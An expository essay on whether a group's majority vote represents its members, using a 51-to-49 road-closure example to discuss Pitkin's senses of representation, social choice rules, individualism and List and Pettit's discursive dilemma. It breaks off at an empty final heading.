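# Can a Group or a Majority Represent Its Members?

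## What it means for a decision to represent the people it binds

People usually report the result of a group's vote as what the group wants. If a town of 100 people votes 51 to 49 to close a road to cars, the next day people say that the town wants the road closed. Whether that is true, and what would make it true, is an old problem in political philosophy. Most of the work on it comes from two fields. The theory of political representation is about how one person or body can speak or act for others. Social choice theory, which is more mathematical and has roots in eighteenth-century France, is about the procedures that turn many people's votes or preferences into one decision.

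A unanimous decision belongs both to each member and to the group as a whole, as Brito Vieira and Runciman (2008) point out in *Representation*. A decision passed by 51 votes to 49 can belong to the group without belonging to each member. The 49 who were outvoted live with a decision that others describe as theirs.

The sentence "the town wants the road closed" runs together three questions:

- Does the town have a want at all, over and above the wants of the people in it?
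- Does the result report what the town's members want?
- Does the result have authority over the 49, so that they ought to put up with it and drive the long way round?

Whether a decision has authority over people, whether it reports their wishes, and whether it expresses an aim of the group are separate questions. If a newspaper had polled the same 100 people, it would have found the same 51 to 49 split. The poll would have reported their wishes as well as the vote did, but the road would have stayed open, because nobody has agreed to obey a newspaper. If all 100 had instead agreed to toss a coin, the result would have had authority over them without reporting what they thought of the road. And a town might keep a policy of car-free streets for sixty years, by which time all its residents had changed. If towns can be group agents (groups organised so that they form, keep and act on aims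 as one agent would), someone could reasonably call that policy an aim of the town even in a year when most residents opposed it. The fairness of a vote bears on its authority but doesn't show that any person or group wants the result, although people often argue that a vote was fair and then conclude that the town wants what was chosen.

### Pitkin's senses of representation

Much of the modern discussion of representation starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Pitkin defined representing as making "present again" and distinguished several senses of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists them as authorisation, accountability, resemblance (which Pitkin called descriptive representation), standing for (symbolic) and acting for (substantive). She was mainly concerned with people who hold office. In the road vote nobody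 holds office, so the representative, if there is one, is the decision itself or the 51 who made it. Among the residents, a parent on the road voted to close it, and a shopkeeper whose customers come by car voted to keep it open.

Authorisation concerns how a representative got the position. If the residents accepted beforehand that a majority would settle the matter, then the parent and the shopkeeper authorised the decision equally, because each authorised the procedure. Thomas Hobbes used this idea to explain how a state begins. As Brito Vieira and Runciman explain his theory, people first agree unanimously to go by majority, and whoever the majority then chooses represents those who voted against as fully as those who voted for. No other sense of representation supports the claim that a decision represents the people who opposed it as strongly. But authorisation sets no standard for how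 well a representative behaves, and most people never agreed to their town's voting rule, because they were born there or moved in after it was set.

Accountability is the power of the represented to punish a representative who ignores them, usually at the next election. After a single vote on a road, there is no representative to vote out. The shopkeeper can call for another vote and try to win people over (one convert makes a tie, two reverse the result), but the 51 people who outvoted her don't answer to her in the meantime. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes another meaning of accountability, which is explaining what one did and why. The vote does badly in this sense too, for both the parent and the shopkeeper, because the 51 may have closed the road for 51 different reasons and the ballots record none of them. If an elected council had closed the road, the two residents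 could at least question its members and then vote against them.

Resemblance is a matter of accurate likeness. The decision to close the road matches the parent's ballot and contradicts the shopkeeper's. The tally of 51 to 49 matches the ballots exactly and still reflects the shopkeeper's opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes "something that is left out" among the components of any representation, and the decision leaves out that opinion. The loss may be unavoidable, since cars can either use the road or not. But a news report that gives only the outcome describes the town less well than one that gives the numbers.

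A decision can represent people by standing for them, as a flag or a monarch stands for a country. Whether it does depends on whether they accept it, which counting votes cannot settle. The shopkeeper may grumble and still say "we decided to close the road", in which case the decision stands for her. It does not stand for her neighbour, who voted the same way but says "they closed it". Wendy Salkin (2024) argues that people become informal representatives of a group when an audience treats their statements as the group's own, whether or not the group had any say. She is writing about unelected spokespeople, but a county office treats the majority in much the same way when it writes "the town wants the road closed" without asking the shopkeeper.

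In the last sense, acting for, a decision represents people if it serves them. Some theorists judge this by the preferences people express, and by that standard the vote acts for the parent and against the shopkeeper. Others judge it by people's interests, which can give the opposite answer, because the closure might bring more people past the shop on foot and send the traffic down the street where the parent's children go to school. This disagreement reflects a long dispute over whether a representative should be a delegate, who follows constituents' wishes, or a trustee, who uses independent judgement on their behalf. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who gave up his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them.

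Pitkin held that a representative must promote the interest of the represented and also act so that they have no objection to what is done for them. The shopkeeper formally objected by voting against the closure. Pitkin then softened the condition, allowing that the wishes of the represented need not determine the action so long as they remain potentially relevant to it. One could say that counting the shopkeeper's ballot made her wishes relevant enough. A stricter reader would answer that her wishes had no bearing on what the town did once 51 people had voted the other way. On either reading, the vote represents her in the sense of authorisation if she accepted the rule. Whether it represents her in any further sense depends on her own attitude to the result or on how the closure turns out.

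Representing can also mean portraying something as something, the way a picture does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the distinction between this and acting for someone from Thomas Fossen. Portraying concerns what is said about a group more than how the group votes. Someone who says "The town wants the road closed" portrays 100 people as one person with one wish, and can do so even if nobody has acted for anybody.

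### What a voting rule computes

Social choice theorists use a much weaker notion of representation, which needs a few definitions. They define a *preference* as a person's ranking of options. The shopkeeper, for example, ranks an open road above a closed one. If the town added the option of closing the road only on Sundays, she might rank it between the two.

A *preference profile* is the list of every member's ranking. The teaching module *Complexities of Majority Voting* describes it as the "public opinion" of a group of voters about a set of options. The road profile has 100 entries. An anonymous profile keeps only the totals, 51 and 49, not who ranked what. Neither records intensity, meaning how strongly a person prefers one option to another. If the closure would ruin the shopkeeper and the parent barely minds either way, their entries still differ only in the order of the options.

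An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns a profile into one decision or one ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* writes it as a function. Give each vote to close the road the value 1 and each vote to keep it open the value −1, and call the votes v₁ to v₁₀₀. *Simple majority rule* adds them up and looks only at the sign of the sum:

- if v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀₀ is greater than 0, close the road;
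- if it is less than 0, keep the road open;
- if it equals 0, the result is a tie.

In the town, the sum is 51 − 49 = 2, so the road closes. A vote of 100 to 0 would give a sum of 100 and the same decision.

Simple majority rule is one of many possible voting rules. With only three voters, there are eight possible combinations of votes, and a rule can assign any of three results to each, which makes 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. One is dictatorship, where the result always matches one particular person's vote. Another is inverse majority rule, where the option that most people reject wins.

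In the technical sense, a decision represents the members only in that a stated rule computed it from their preferences. The closure therefore represents the shopkeeper as much as the parent, because the shopkeeper's −1 went into the sum with everyone else's. But a dictatorship's decision would represent her too, since her vote would still be an input to the function even though it could never change the result. Calling a decision representative in this sense describes how it was made, without implying approval.

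The Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science's *Social Choice Theory* describes the outputs of aggregation rules as relations that theorists interpret as "collective preferences", and adds that they may lack properties that individual preferences have. With three or more options, for instance, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is called a majority cycle. In the road vote, the arithmetic yields the number 2, and anyone who reads that number as what the town wants has added an interpretation that they have to defend on other grounds.

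Theorists compare rules by the conditions they satisfy. The least controversial is probably the *Pareto condition*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must rank it higher. The condition doesn't apply to the original vote, because the residents disagree. But suppose the town could close the road with either a gate that opens for ambulances or a concrete wall. All 100 residents prefer the gate to the wall, including the 49 who want neither. The Pareto condition then requires the town to rank the gate above the wall, but it doesn't determine whether the town should close the road at all. Dictatorship also satisfies the condition, since the dictator prefers the gate like everyone else.

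### Three kinds of individualism

People who doubt that a town can want anything often appeal to individualism. The word covers three separate claims, and people can easily argue for one and think they have established another.

Methodological individualism is the doctrine that one should explain social events by what individuals want, believe and do. Joseph Schumpeter coined the name in 1908, and his teacher Max Weber gave the doctrine its classic statement in *Economy and Society* (1922). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, Weber accepted everyday talk of states and companies making plans, but asked sociologists to treat such bodies as the results of particular people's actions. A follower of Weber can accept a newspaper report that the town wants the road closed, but would explain the closure by what the parent and the other 50 wanted,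 believed and did.

The claim that groups do not exist goes further. Philosophers call it ontological individualism, and Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, states it as the view that only individuals and their properties exist. Normative individualism is about value: only individuals' interests matter in judging a decision. (Some writers, Robeyns among them, use "methodological individualism" for a package that includes the claim about existence. Weber's doctrine was about explanation.)

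In the 1950s and 1960s, critics such as Steven Lukes complained that the individualism of Karl Popper and his student J.W.N. Watkins, supposedly a rule of method, was really a claim about what the world contains. Weber had earlier called it a "tremendous misunderstanding" to suppose that an individualistic method implies individualistic values.

A person can hold any one of the three and reject the other two. A historian who is an individualist only about method might explain the closure entirely by the residents' motives. The same historian could also regard the town as a real thing that owns the road and outlives its inhabitants, and believe that its good name matters in itself, whether or not anyone living there benefits.

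Someone else might think that the town consists only of people and still prefer explanations at the level of the group. Christian List and Kai Spiekermann (2013) have argued for such explanations when very many arrangements of individuals could produce the same group-level fact, and that fact would have the same effect under any of them. For example, the barriers on the road went up because a majority voted for them. About 10²⁹ different sets of 51 residents could have formed that majority, and the barriers would have gone up for any of them, so listing the actual 51 adds little to the explanation. If this person also wants to save an old oak beside the road for its own sake, whatever the residents gain or lose, they have given up normative individualism as well.

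Robeyns provides the remaining case in her defence of the capability approach, a framework associated with the economist Amartya Sen that judges social arrangements by what people are really able to do and be. The approach treats individuals as the only units of ultimate moral concern, which she argues is compatible with recognising social structures and people's dependence on one another. A planner could go further than she does and hold that the town is a real agent with its own aims, whose behaviour nobody could explain from the residents' motives alone. The planner could still judge the closure only by its effects on the parent, the shopkeeper and the other 98.

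None of this settles what the 49 who lost the vote owe the 51 who won. If towns do not exist, a town can't want anything, but 100 people can still promise one another to abide by a vote. Normative individualism doesn't favour either side by itself, since the shopkeeper and the members of the majority are all individuals.

Four views of such votes have had serious defenders, and a person can hold more than one of them because they answer different questions. Some hold that only individuals have wants, so "the town wants the road closed" is at best shorthand for facts about 100 people. Others hold that a group organised in the right way can have its own aims, even ones that most of its members don't share. Defenders of majority rule argue that the 51 can decide for all 100 because everyone had an equal say under a rule that everyone has reason to accept. Their critics answer that the 51 speak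 only for themselves, and that calling the closure the town's decision hides the fact that one part of the town imposed it on the other.

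## The view that only individuals have wants

If only individuals have wants, a town that votes 51 to 49 to close a road has not come to want anything. Fifty-one people want the road closed, 49 want it open, and a rule has turned their ballots into a decision. The case for this view comes mostly from economists and sociologists of the first two-thirds of the twentieth century, who were arguing about prices and method more than about voting. None of them set it out in full, but their arguments fit together like this:

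1. Wanting something takes a mind.
2. A town has no mind besides the minds of the people who live in it.
3. So a town has no wants of its own. Anything its residents want for the town is a want of theirs.
4. When people say that a town acts, particular residents or officials act.
5. A group decision is what comes out when people feed their separate choices into an agreed rule.
6. A rule has no mind either, so what comes out of it is not a want, and nobody has reason to expect it to look like one.

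Steps 1 to 3 come from Schumpeter, step 4 from Weber and the economist Ludwig von Mises, and steps 5 and 6 from James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, two economists who studied voting.

### Schumpeter on social wants

Schumpeter (1908), in *On the Concept of Social Value*, argued that only individuals can feel wants, and that society has "no brain or nerves" to feel them with. He was replying to economists who had begun to write that society, not the individual, sets the value of things. One of them, Professor Seligman, described a group that compares its members' preferences and finds that it misses an apple three times as much as a nut. Society can't miss an apple, and it doesn't own the apples either. How much a person values another loaf depends on how much bread that person has, not on the country's total stock, so the same goods can have different values in two equally wealthy countries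 if their wealth is distributed differently.

The argument that only individuals have wants doesn't assume that people are selfish. People also want things for their community. Schumpeter's example was battleships, which nobody wants for private use, but he held that individuals, or agents acting for them, still feel these wants. The parent in the road vote may want the closure for the sake of other people's children, and the want is still the parent's. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock likewise allowed the people in their models to be egoists, altruists or any mixture. They assumed only that separate people are likely to want the group to do different things, and that some of these differences would remain even if everyone knew the facts.

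Schumpeter took talk of society valuing things as a metaphor for the way individuals influence one another. He didn't think it exactly wrong, but he thought economists should avoid it because it invites misreading. A market price, for instance, doesn't measure how much a good matters to the community, though it can be misread that way. The buyer who is only just willing to pay the price may be the poorest buyer or the one who cares least, and the price doesn't show which. Similarly, a tally of votes doesn't record how strongly voters feel.

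He made one exception, for a communist society. It could have social wants in the strict sense, he wrote, because the whole community consciously asserts them and controls the means of meeting them, much as a man alone on an island controls the means of meeting his own. Economists could then draw utility curves for society, which show how much satisfaction each further unit of a good brings. He conceded that someone would have to determine "somewhat artificially" what such a society wanted.

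The exception is hard to reconcile with the remark about brains, since a communist society has no brain either. If deciding things jointly is enough to give it wants, then a town that jointly owns its roads and votes on them should have wants too. One condition Schumpeter set for treating market prices as society's own valuations was that members meet to express their wants and all count equally, whatever their wealth. The town's vote meets that condition far better than any market does.

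One way to defend Schumpeter is to restrict his exception to wants that everyone asserts, which would exclude any decision that 49 people oppose. Another is to read "artificially" literally. The planners would calculate a figure by some procedure and call it society's want, and the figure would represent the members only in the technical sense, as the output of a rule. Schumpeter didn't choose between these readings, and he didn't need to in a paper about prices. The second fits better with his view that wants belong to people who can feel them.

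Another objection to step 1 is that a want need not be a feeling. Schumpeter had felt wants in mind, but a company can plan to open a branch in another city without feeling anything. Anyone who counts a settled plan as a kind of want will reject the step, as philosophers who believe in group agents do.

### Who acts when a town acts

Weber focused on individuals because he was asking what a sociologist can understand. Someone who sees a man chopping wood can ask whether he is earning a wage, gathering fuel or working off anger, but can't ask this about a cell in his arm. In Weber's *Definition of Sociology*, only individual people have such motives, so for the sociologist there is no collective personality that acts. But Weber allowed that lawyers may find it convenient, or even indispensable, to treat a state or a company as a person with rights and duties. A follower of Weber can therefore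 accept that the shopkeeper may sue the town over the closure.

Mises wrote in *Human Action* (1949) that the hangman, not the state, executes the criminal. The execution counts as an act of the state because of the meaning that the hangman and everyone else attach to it. Road barriers work the same way. When two council workers put them up, drivers turn round and the police leave the barriers alone, but the police take down identical barriers that two neighbours put up at night. The physical movements are the same, but other people understand the barriers differently.

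Mises counted municipalities among the real factors that shape events, and he thought it pointless to argue over whether one may speak of a collective's will. He claimed that someone who had traced what all the individuals did, and what they meant by it, would know everything about the collective. He was more suspicious of the word "we", which always leaves open who belongs to it. His example was a Canadian who has never tried skating and boasts that "we" are the best ice hockey players in the world. That boast fools nobody, but he thought the same use of "we" has real influence in political and economic argument.

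Looking for the people behind a collective noun also helps predict and explain what groups do. The economist Mancur Olson pointed out that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each would do better to let the others do the work or pay for it. All 100 residents of a town may want the snow cleared from the road, but someone who reports that "the town wants the snow cleared" may be wrong to expect anyone to start shoveling soon. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the social theorist Jon Elster similarly criticized Marxists in the 1980s for holding that capitalists keep some workers unemployed in order to hold wages down. Each capitalist would profit by hiring more workers and leaving the restraint to competitors, so the shared interest alone doesn't explain the unemployment.

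### A decision as the output of a rule

Buchanan and Tullock applied this way of thinking to majority voting. In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, the fourth chapter of their book, they described two ways to think about a collective decision. One treats the group as the decision-maker and ranks its choices against some goal of the group. The other, which they adopted, treats only the participants as decision-makers. On this view, a group decision is the result of applying agreed rules to people's separate choices.

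By a rational person they meant, roughly, someone who can rank the options and does so consistently, so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C. They could see no reason to expect a group's decisions to have this kind of order, and no reason to think it would be desirable if they did. (Buchanan had already used the point in 1954 against the economist Kenneth Arrow, in a defence of majority cycles.)

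In one of their examples, a resident who votes to hire some police officers would, if consistent, vote to hire more at a lower wage. The town would not necessarily hire more, because another resident may think it has enough officers at any wage, and the result depends on the voting rule. If every new post needed the approval of all 100 residents, that one resident could block any increase.

Inferring individual wants from the group's decision is no safer. According to Buchanan and Tullock, the result of a vote doesn't directly show what any particular person chose, or even what the average person chose. They also gave reasons to think that people choose less carefully when voting than when shopping. Voters can't know the outcome in advance, have trouble estimating their own share of the costs and benefits, and know that the group will decide anyway. People also trade votes. A resident who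 doesn't care about the road might vote to close it in return for a neighbour's support for a new library. So even the claim that 51 people want the road closed goes slightly beyond what the ballots establish.

If the six steps hold, then "the town wants the road closed" can mean at most that applying majority rule to 100 ballots produced a decision to close it. The decision represents the residents only in the technical sense. If the town had required a two-thirds majority, the same 51 votes would have left the road open, although nobody's wants had changed. It would be odd to say that the town wanted the road closed under one rule and open under the other. A believer in group agents could reply that the voting rule is part of how a town makes up its mind, as wiring is part of how a brain does, and that a differently wired brain might want something else. That reply assumes the town has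 something like a mind, which contradicts steps 2 and 6.

Talk of the town's wants is sometimes harmless. All 100 residents preferred the gate to the concrete wall, so a reporter who wrote that the town preferred the gate would misdescribe nobody. Buchanan and Tullock accepted that someone could define a group's goals this way when its members widely share them. But they complained that the approach starts by assuming agreement, which leaves little room for people who want different things from politics.

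They also conceded that "group" could replace "individual" throughout their analysis without much changing the results, which weakens their postulate somewhat. They kept to individuals because they believed that choosing can only take place in individual minds. That belief may well be right, but the success of the models could not confirm it, because the models would work about as well for parties or delegations.

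Treating a group as a single voter can hide disagreement among its members. *What's the Alternative?* (Elster 2023) gives an example from the Federal Convention of 1787, which drafted the United States Constitution. Each state's delegation cast one vote, decided by counting its members' votes. The record that a state voted yes doesn't show whether its delegates were nearly evenly split, and historians have had to work that out by painstakingly comparing other evidence. Someone who treated each state as a single voter could calculate the Convention's decisions correctly without ever learning which delegates had lost the vote within their own delegation.

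### Objections from the social side

The sociologist Lukes (1968), in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, asked what counts as a fact about an individual. He arranged the possibilities from the least social to the most:

- genetic make-up and brain states;
- aggression, gratification, and responses to a stimulus;
- co-operation, power and esteem;
- cashing cheques, saluting and voting.

Facts of the last kind depend on institutions. A pencil cross on a slip of paper is a vote only if there is an electorate and a rule for counting votes, just as nobody could cash a cheque without banks.

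Lukes then argued that the individualist faces a dilemma. If explanations may mention only facts of the first three kinds, most of the explanations that people accept in ordinary life and in social science are ruled out, and nobody has shown how to replace them with facts about nerves or drives. If explanations may mention voting and cashing cheques, the doctrine is "harmless, but also pointless", because the institutions are still there, "swept under the carpet". He saw no reason to make people talk about the bank-teller and never about the bank.

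Weber had partly answered this decades earlier by arguing that people have ideas of collective bodies in their heads and act on them. A state exists largely because many individuals act on the belief that it exists or ought to. On this account, the shopkeeper's vote presupposes the town in that she, the other residents and the clerk who counts the ballots all believe in the town and its rules. Elster adds that individuals find institutions already in place only because other individuals made them earlier, and that this history is no longer visible. But the people who made the town's rules also lived under older rules, and so did the people before them. To find individuals without institutions, one would have to go back to something like Hobbes's thought experiment, which Lukes quotes, of men who spring fully grown from the earth like mushrooms.

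The objection makes it hard to claim that sentences about the town are just shorthand for sentences about its residents, because the longer version would still contain words like "vote", "resident" and "council". Lukes made the same criticism of the claim that "army" is only the plural of "soldier". Statements about an army are true because of facts about soldiers, but they don't mean the same thing as statements about soldiers, and without armies there would be no soldiers. Even so, someone can accept that the shopkeeper's vote makes no sense without the town and still hold that she, not the town, wants the road open.

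Economics comes closer than other fields to treating individualism as official doctrine. Arrow (1994), himself an economist, argued in *Methodological Individualism and Social Knowledge* that standard economic models contain social elements that cannot be reduced to individual behaviour. One of his examples, which Elster quotes at length, is a market with only two firms. If the firms choose how much to produce, as the French economist Augustin Cournot assumed, the model gives one result. If they choose prices instead, every buyer goes to the cheaper seller, and under simple assumptions the result is the same as under full competition. Only the rules differ between the two versions, since the firms and customers are the same, and Arrow asked who sets such rules in real life.

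Elster admitted that he had little competence in the economics, but he concluded from the literature that the form of competition may itself result from firms' choices. In the case of voting, Arrow's point can help the individualist. It counts against deriving outcomes from wants alone, which Buchanan and Tullock never tried to do. They said that the outcome also depends on the rule, so they refused to call it the group's goal. They had more trouble explaining where rules come from. They saw that people need a rule in order to choose a rule, and so on without end, and they stopped the regress by supposing that everyone agrees at the constitutional stage. They offered this assumption as a standard for judging rules and didn't rely on it as history. It doesn't explain how a town whose residents were mostly born there came to decide things by majority.

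Arrow thought the limits of the individualist method showed most strongly with information. He suggested that it might be easier to think of information as producing more information, leaving individuals out. This is somewhat plausible for the road. Most residents will have voted partly on a traffic count that they didn't make and couldn't check, and that count may have led to a report, which led to the proposal they voted on. But people made the count and wrote the report, and Elster fairly complains that Arrow never spelled the argument out. As it stands, the argument suggests that what residents know is partly a social product, but not that their wants belong to anybody else.

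The most precise objection comes from List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*. They accept that political events result from what individuals think and do, but argue that some explanations must stay at the level of the group. One of their examples is the hypothesis that democracies don't go to war with one another. The usual explanation is that democratic institutions favour compromise, and these institutions can take so many forms that an account of particular citizens would miss the cause.

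In reply, Elster imagines a house of cards in a gusty place. It is certain to fall eventually, but he thinks that only the particular gust and the order in which the cards fell explain the collapse as it happened. He admits that he prefers such explanations partly for aesthetic reasons. In the road vote, each side has part of the explanation. List and Spiekermann are right about the step from the majority to the barriers, because the barriers would have gone up for any majority. But the majority itself was fragile, since the road would have stayed open by 49 votes to 48 if three of the 51 had stayed at home. Explaining why those three voted requires looking at them as individuals.

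Even where a group-level explanation is better, the group-level fact need not be a want. The average age of the town's residents is a fact about the group that affects how many school places it needs, but it isn't a want. The majority vote for closure could be the same kind of fact. To show that the vote amounts to an aim of the town, someone would have to show that the town keeps aims and acts on them as an agent does. List has argued elsewhere that some groups do, but his paper with Spiekermann doesn't depend on that claim.

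### From "no wants" to "no spokesperson"

Schumpeter opened his paper by saying that his question was purely one of method and had nothing to do with "the great problems of individualism and collectivism". His conclusions support this. The theory he criticised defended free competition by claiming that it gives every worker, landowner and capitalist what their contribution is worth to the community. He undermined that defence by denying that market prices express the community's valuations, but he did not offer a defence of socialism. Weber thought that even a socialist economy would need an individualist explanation, because a sociologist would still have to ask what motives led its members and officials to set it up and keep it going. Elster says he accepts individualism as a method but rejects it as a political programme of minimal government. A resident who agrees with all six steps could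 vote to put every road in the country into public ownership, or to sell them all.

Even if a group has no wants, it doesn't follow that nobody can speak for it, though people sometimes draw that conclusion from the argument. A lawyer can represent 30 tenants against their landlord although the tenants share no mind and some of them dislike one another. The lawyer speaks for them because each of them signed an agreement. Mises also allowed for this in *Human Action*, where he wrote that one person can act for a whole group when the other members cause or allow that person's act to concern them. Some representatives don't need an agreement. A guardian can speak for several small children who have never agreed to anything, because the guardian's job is to protect their interests.

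"The town has no wants" implies "nobody may speak for the town" only with a further premise, perhaps that a person may speak for others only if each of them consents, or only if doing so serves the interests of each. Either premise could rule out the mayor's writing to the county on behalf of all 100 residents, since the shopkeeper may never have agreed to majority rule and the closure may well hurt her. But the argument would then rest on that premise, and the point about brains and nerves would add nothing. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged that their theory of constitutions has implications for what people ought to do only for someone who accepts individual consent as its basis.

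A spokesperson can honestly report what a group has decided, even when its members want different things. If 16 tenants want to settle and 14 want to go to court, their lawyer can't truthfully tell the landlord that the tenants want to settle. But if the tenants agreed beforehand to go by majority, the lawyer can say that they have decided to settle. Similarly, the mayor could write to the county that the town voted 51 to 49 to close the road, without saying what the town wants.

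Even if the town had a mind and wanted the road closed, the shopkeeper would still have a complaint, because the town's want would be no more hers than the parent's is. Anyone who claimed to speak for her would still have to show that she had agreed to it or that it served her interests.

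## The view that groups can have aims of their own

The philosophers Philip Pettit and Christian List agree with the individualists that a group consists of its members and their organisation, and that it has no feelings. But they argue that some groups have aims and act on them as an agent does, and that you can't always find out what such a group thinks about a question by asking its members. Their argument starts from a problem that arises in courts.

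### Three judges and two questions

Suppose a customer sues a builder for breach of contract. By law, the builder is liable only if two things are true: the two of them had a valid contract, and the builder did something that a contract of that kind forbids. Three judges hear the case and reach these views:

| | Valid contract? | Forbidden conduct? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
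| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly. But if the court decides every question by majority vote, it will find that both conditions for liability hold and that the builder isn't liable. This happens because judges 1 and 3 think there was a contract and judges 2 and 3 think the builder did what it forbids, but only judge 3 thinks both.

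The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to cases like this. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls the general problem the *discursive dilemma*, because it can trouble any group that gives reasons for its decisions. In one of his examples, three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose giving up the rise, but each condition has the support of two workers. If the chair takes a show of hands on each condition and derives the decision from the results, the company gives up the pay rise against the wishes of all three.

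### The impossibility theorem

It would be natural to blame majority voting. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that many other procedures have the same defect. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who have to judge two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true. They assume that each member's judgements are complete (the member accepts each claim or its negation), consistent, and closed under deduction (the member accepts whatever follows from the claims they already accept). They want the group's judgements to have these features too, and they place three conditions on the procedure:

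- *Universal domain*: it works for every combination of views that such members could hold.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which view.
- *Systematicity*: the group's answer on a claim depends only on the members' answers on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

No procedure meets all of these demands. List and Pettit (2004) compare the result with Arrow's older theorem about combining people's rankings of options.

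The proof begins from the fact that anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters matters, so the group must treat two claims with equal support alike. In the builder's case, two judges think there was a contract, two think the builder did what it forbids, and two think that these first two claims are not both true. The court must therefore accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it also contradicts itself, because rejecting "not both" means accepting that there was a contract, which it has rejected. For a larger odd number of judges, the same result follows from adding pairs in which one judge accepts the first two claims and the other rejects them. For an even number, the judges can split equally between "both" and "not both", and the court must then accept both of these or neither.

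The theorem also applies to two-thirds majorities, and even to a rule that always sides with the minority. It doesn't establish how often groups contradict themselves. Many groups agree enough that majority voting never leads them into contradiction, but they have no guarantee of this.

Pettit argues that groups with a purpose will meet the problem sooner or later, even if they never vote on several connected questions at one meeting. To pursue its purpose, a group has to make judgements about what to do and how. These judgements go on record, and eventually the group faces a new question on which only one answer is consistent with them. If the members vote freely on that question, the majority may choose another answer. A group that lets this happen repeatedly will act at cross purposes, and neither its members nor outsiders will take it seriously. To stay consistent, it must therefore be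 prepared to overrule a majority of its members on some questions.

### What the ways out cost

The court can vote on the two conditions and apply the law to the results. The builder then loses, although two of the three judges think he should win. Pettit thinks groups with a purpose usually have to do something like this, but the procedure gives members a reason to misreport their views. For example, judge 1 believes that there was a contract and that the builder kept to it. By voting that there was no contract, judge 1 can create a majority against the customer on that condition and get the verdict he thinks is correct.

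Deciding by premises also requires agreement on which questions are the premises. In a contract case, the law settles this. List and Pettit point out that in other groups, one person's premise may be another's conclusion. One resident might consider a library and a swimming pool separately, decide that the town should have each, and conclude that it should have both. Another might start out convinced that the town can't have both and then work out which to oppose.

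Voting only on liability avoids these difficulties. The builder wins by two votes to one, so the verdict matches what most of the judges think. But the court can't tell the customer which condition failed, because two of the three judges would say of each condition that it held. If the court publishes those votes, it makes its contradiction public, and if it takes no view on the conditions, a later court gets no guidance about similar contracts. The judges would still have to choose what to vote on after discussing the case. Pettit, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, complains that the ideal of deciding by discussion doesn't settle whether people should then vote on the premises or on the conclusion.

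A group that meets repeatedly can treat its earlier decisions as fixed. Pettit imagines a political party that votes in March against raising taxes and in June for spending more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more or less on everything else. Suppose it has three members:

| | Raise taxes? | Defence spending | Other spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | more | less |
| B | no | less | more |
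| C | yes | more | more |

If the party stands by its decisions of March and June, it must cut other spending in September, although B and C both want more of it. The result also depends on the order in which the party takes its decisions. If it had settled taxes and other spending first, it would have had to cut defence. If it had settled the two kinds of spending first, it would have had to raise taxes. These three programmes are the ones that A, B and C wanted from the start, so whoever sets the agenda can choose which member gets everything. The party can also go back on an earlier decision, and Pettit expects that it sometimes will, but nobody would rely on a party that did so every time.

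List and Pettit discuss other ways for a group to avoid inconsistent answers. It can let one person or a small board decide whenever the votes conflict, as companies often do, and give up equality among its members. Or it can demand very large majorities. With three connected questions, requiring more than two-thirds support for any answer keeps the group consistent. Fewer than a third of the members disagree with each answer, so at least one member must agree with all of them. But the three judges split two to one on every question, so their court would decide nothing under this rule.

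The problem also disappears if an odd number of members can stand in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's views match that person's, which are consistent. Discussion may bring opinions closer to this pattern, but List and Pettit don't claim that it always will. The remaining options are to live with contradictions or to refuse to draw conclusions from what the group has accepted. List and Pettit dismiss both because such judgements could hardly guide what a group does.

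### From consistency to a mind

The argument so far has been about procedures, and Buchanan and Tullock could accept all of it. They saw no reason to expect a group's decisions to be orderly in the way a person's are. Pettit would reply that some groups do make orderly decisions, because their members make sure of it.

To argue that groups can have minds, he relies on a view that he says many philosophers share. On this view, something has beliefs and aims if it keeps them over time, revises them when they conflict, and acts on them, at least in favourable conditions. A party that follows the majority at each meeting fails this test. It would fail even if its members knew one another's intentions perfectly, which philosophers such as Michael Bratman have treated as central to acting together. A party that overrides its September majority to keep its earlier promises comes much closer to passing.

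The judgements of such a group depend only indirectly on its members' judgements. Suppose three other judges hear a similar case. Two of them think that there was no contract and no forbidden conduct, and the third thinks that there were both. Like the judges in the first court, they are two to one against liability. But if both courts decide by voting on the premises, the builder wins in this court and loses in the other, so nobody could predict either verdict from the judges' views on liability alone. *Group Agency and Supervenience* (2006) calls this dependence "setwise" rather than "proposition-wise", because the group's answer to one question depends on the members' answers to a set of questions.

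None of this adds anything to the group besides its members and their organisation. According to Pettit, copying all the members' judgements and their readiness to follow a certain procedure would also copy every judgement of the group. Even so, the group's judgement can differ from every member's. After counting the votes on the three conditions, the worker-owners' chair can announce that the company intends to give up the pay rise, though no worker intends it yet. The workers form the intention afterwards, because the company has. Pettit uses this to answer the objection that counting the company as well as the three workers means counting the same thing twice. The company can't exist without the workers, but it can form attitudes that none of them has.

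### A worse reporter of its members

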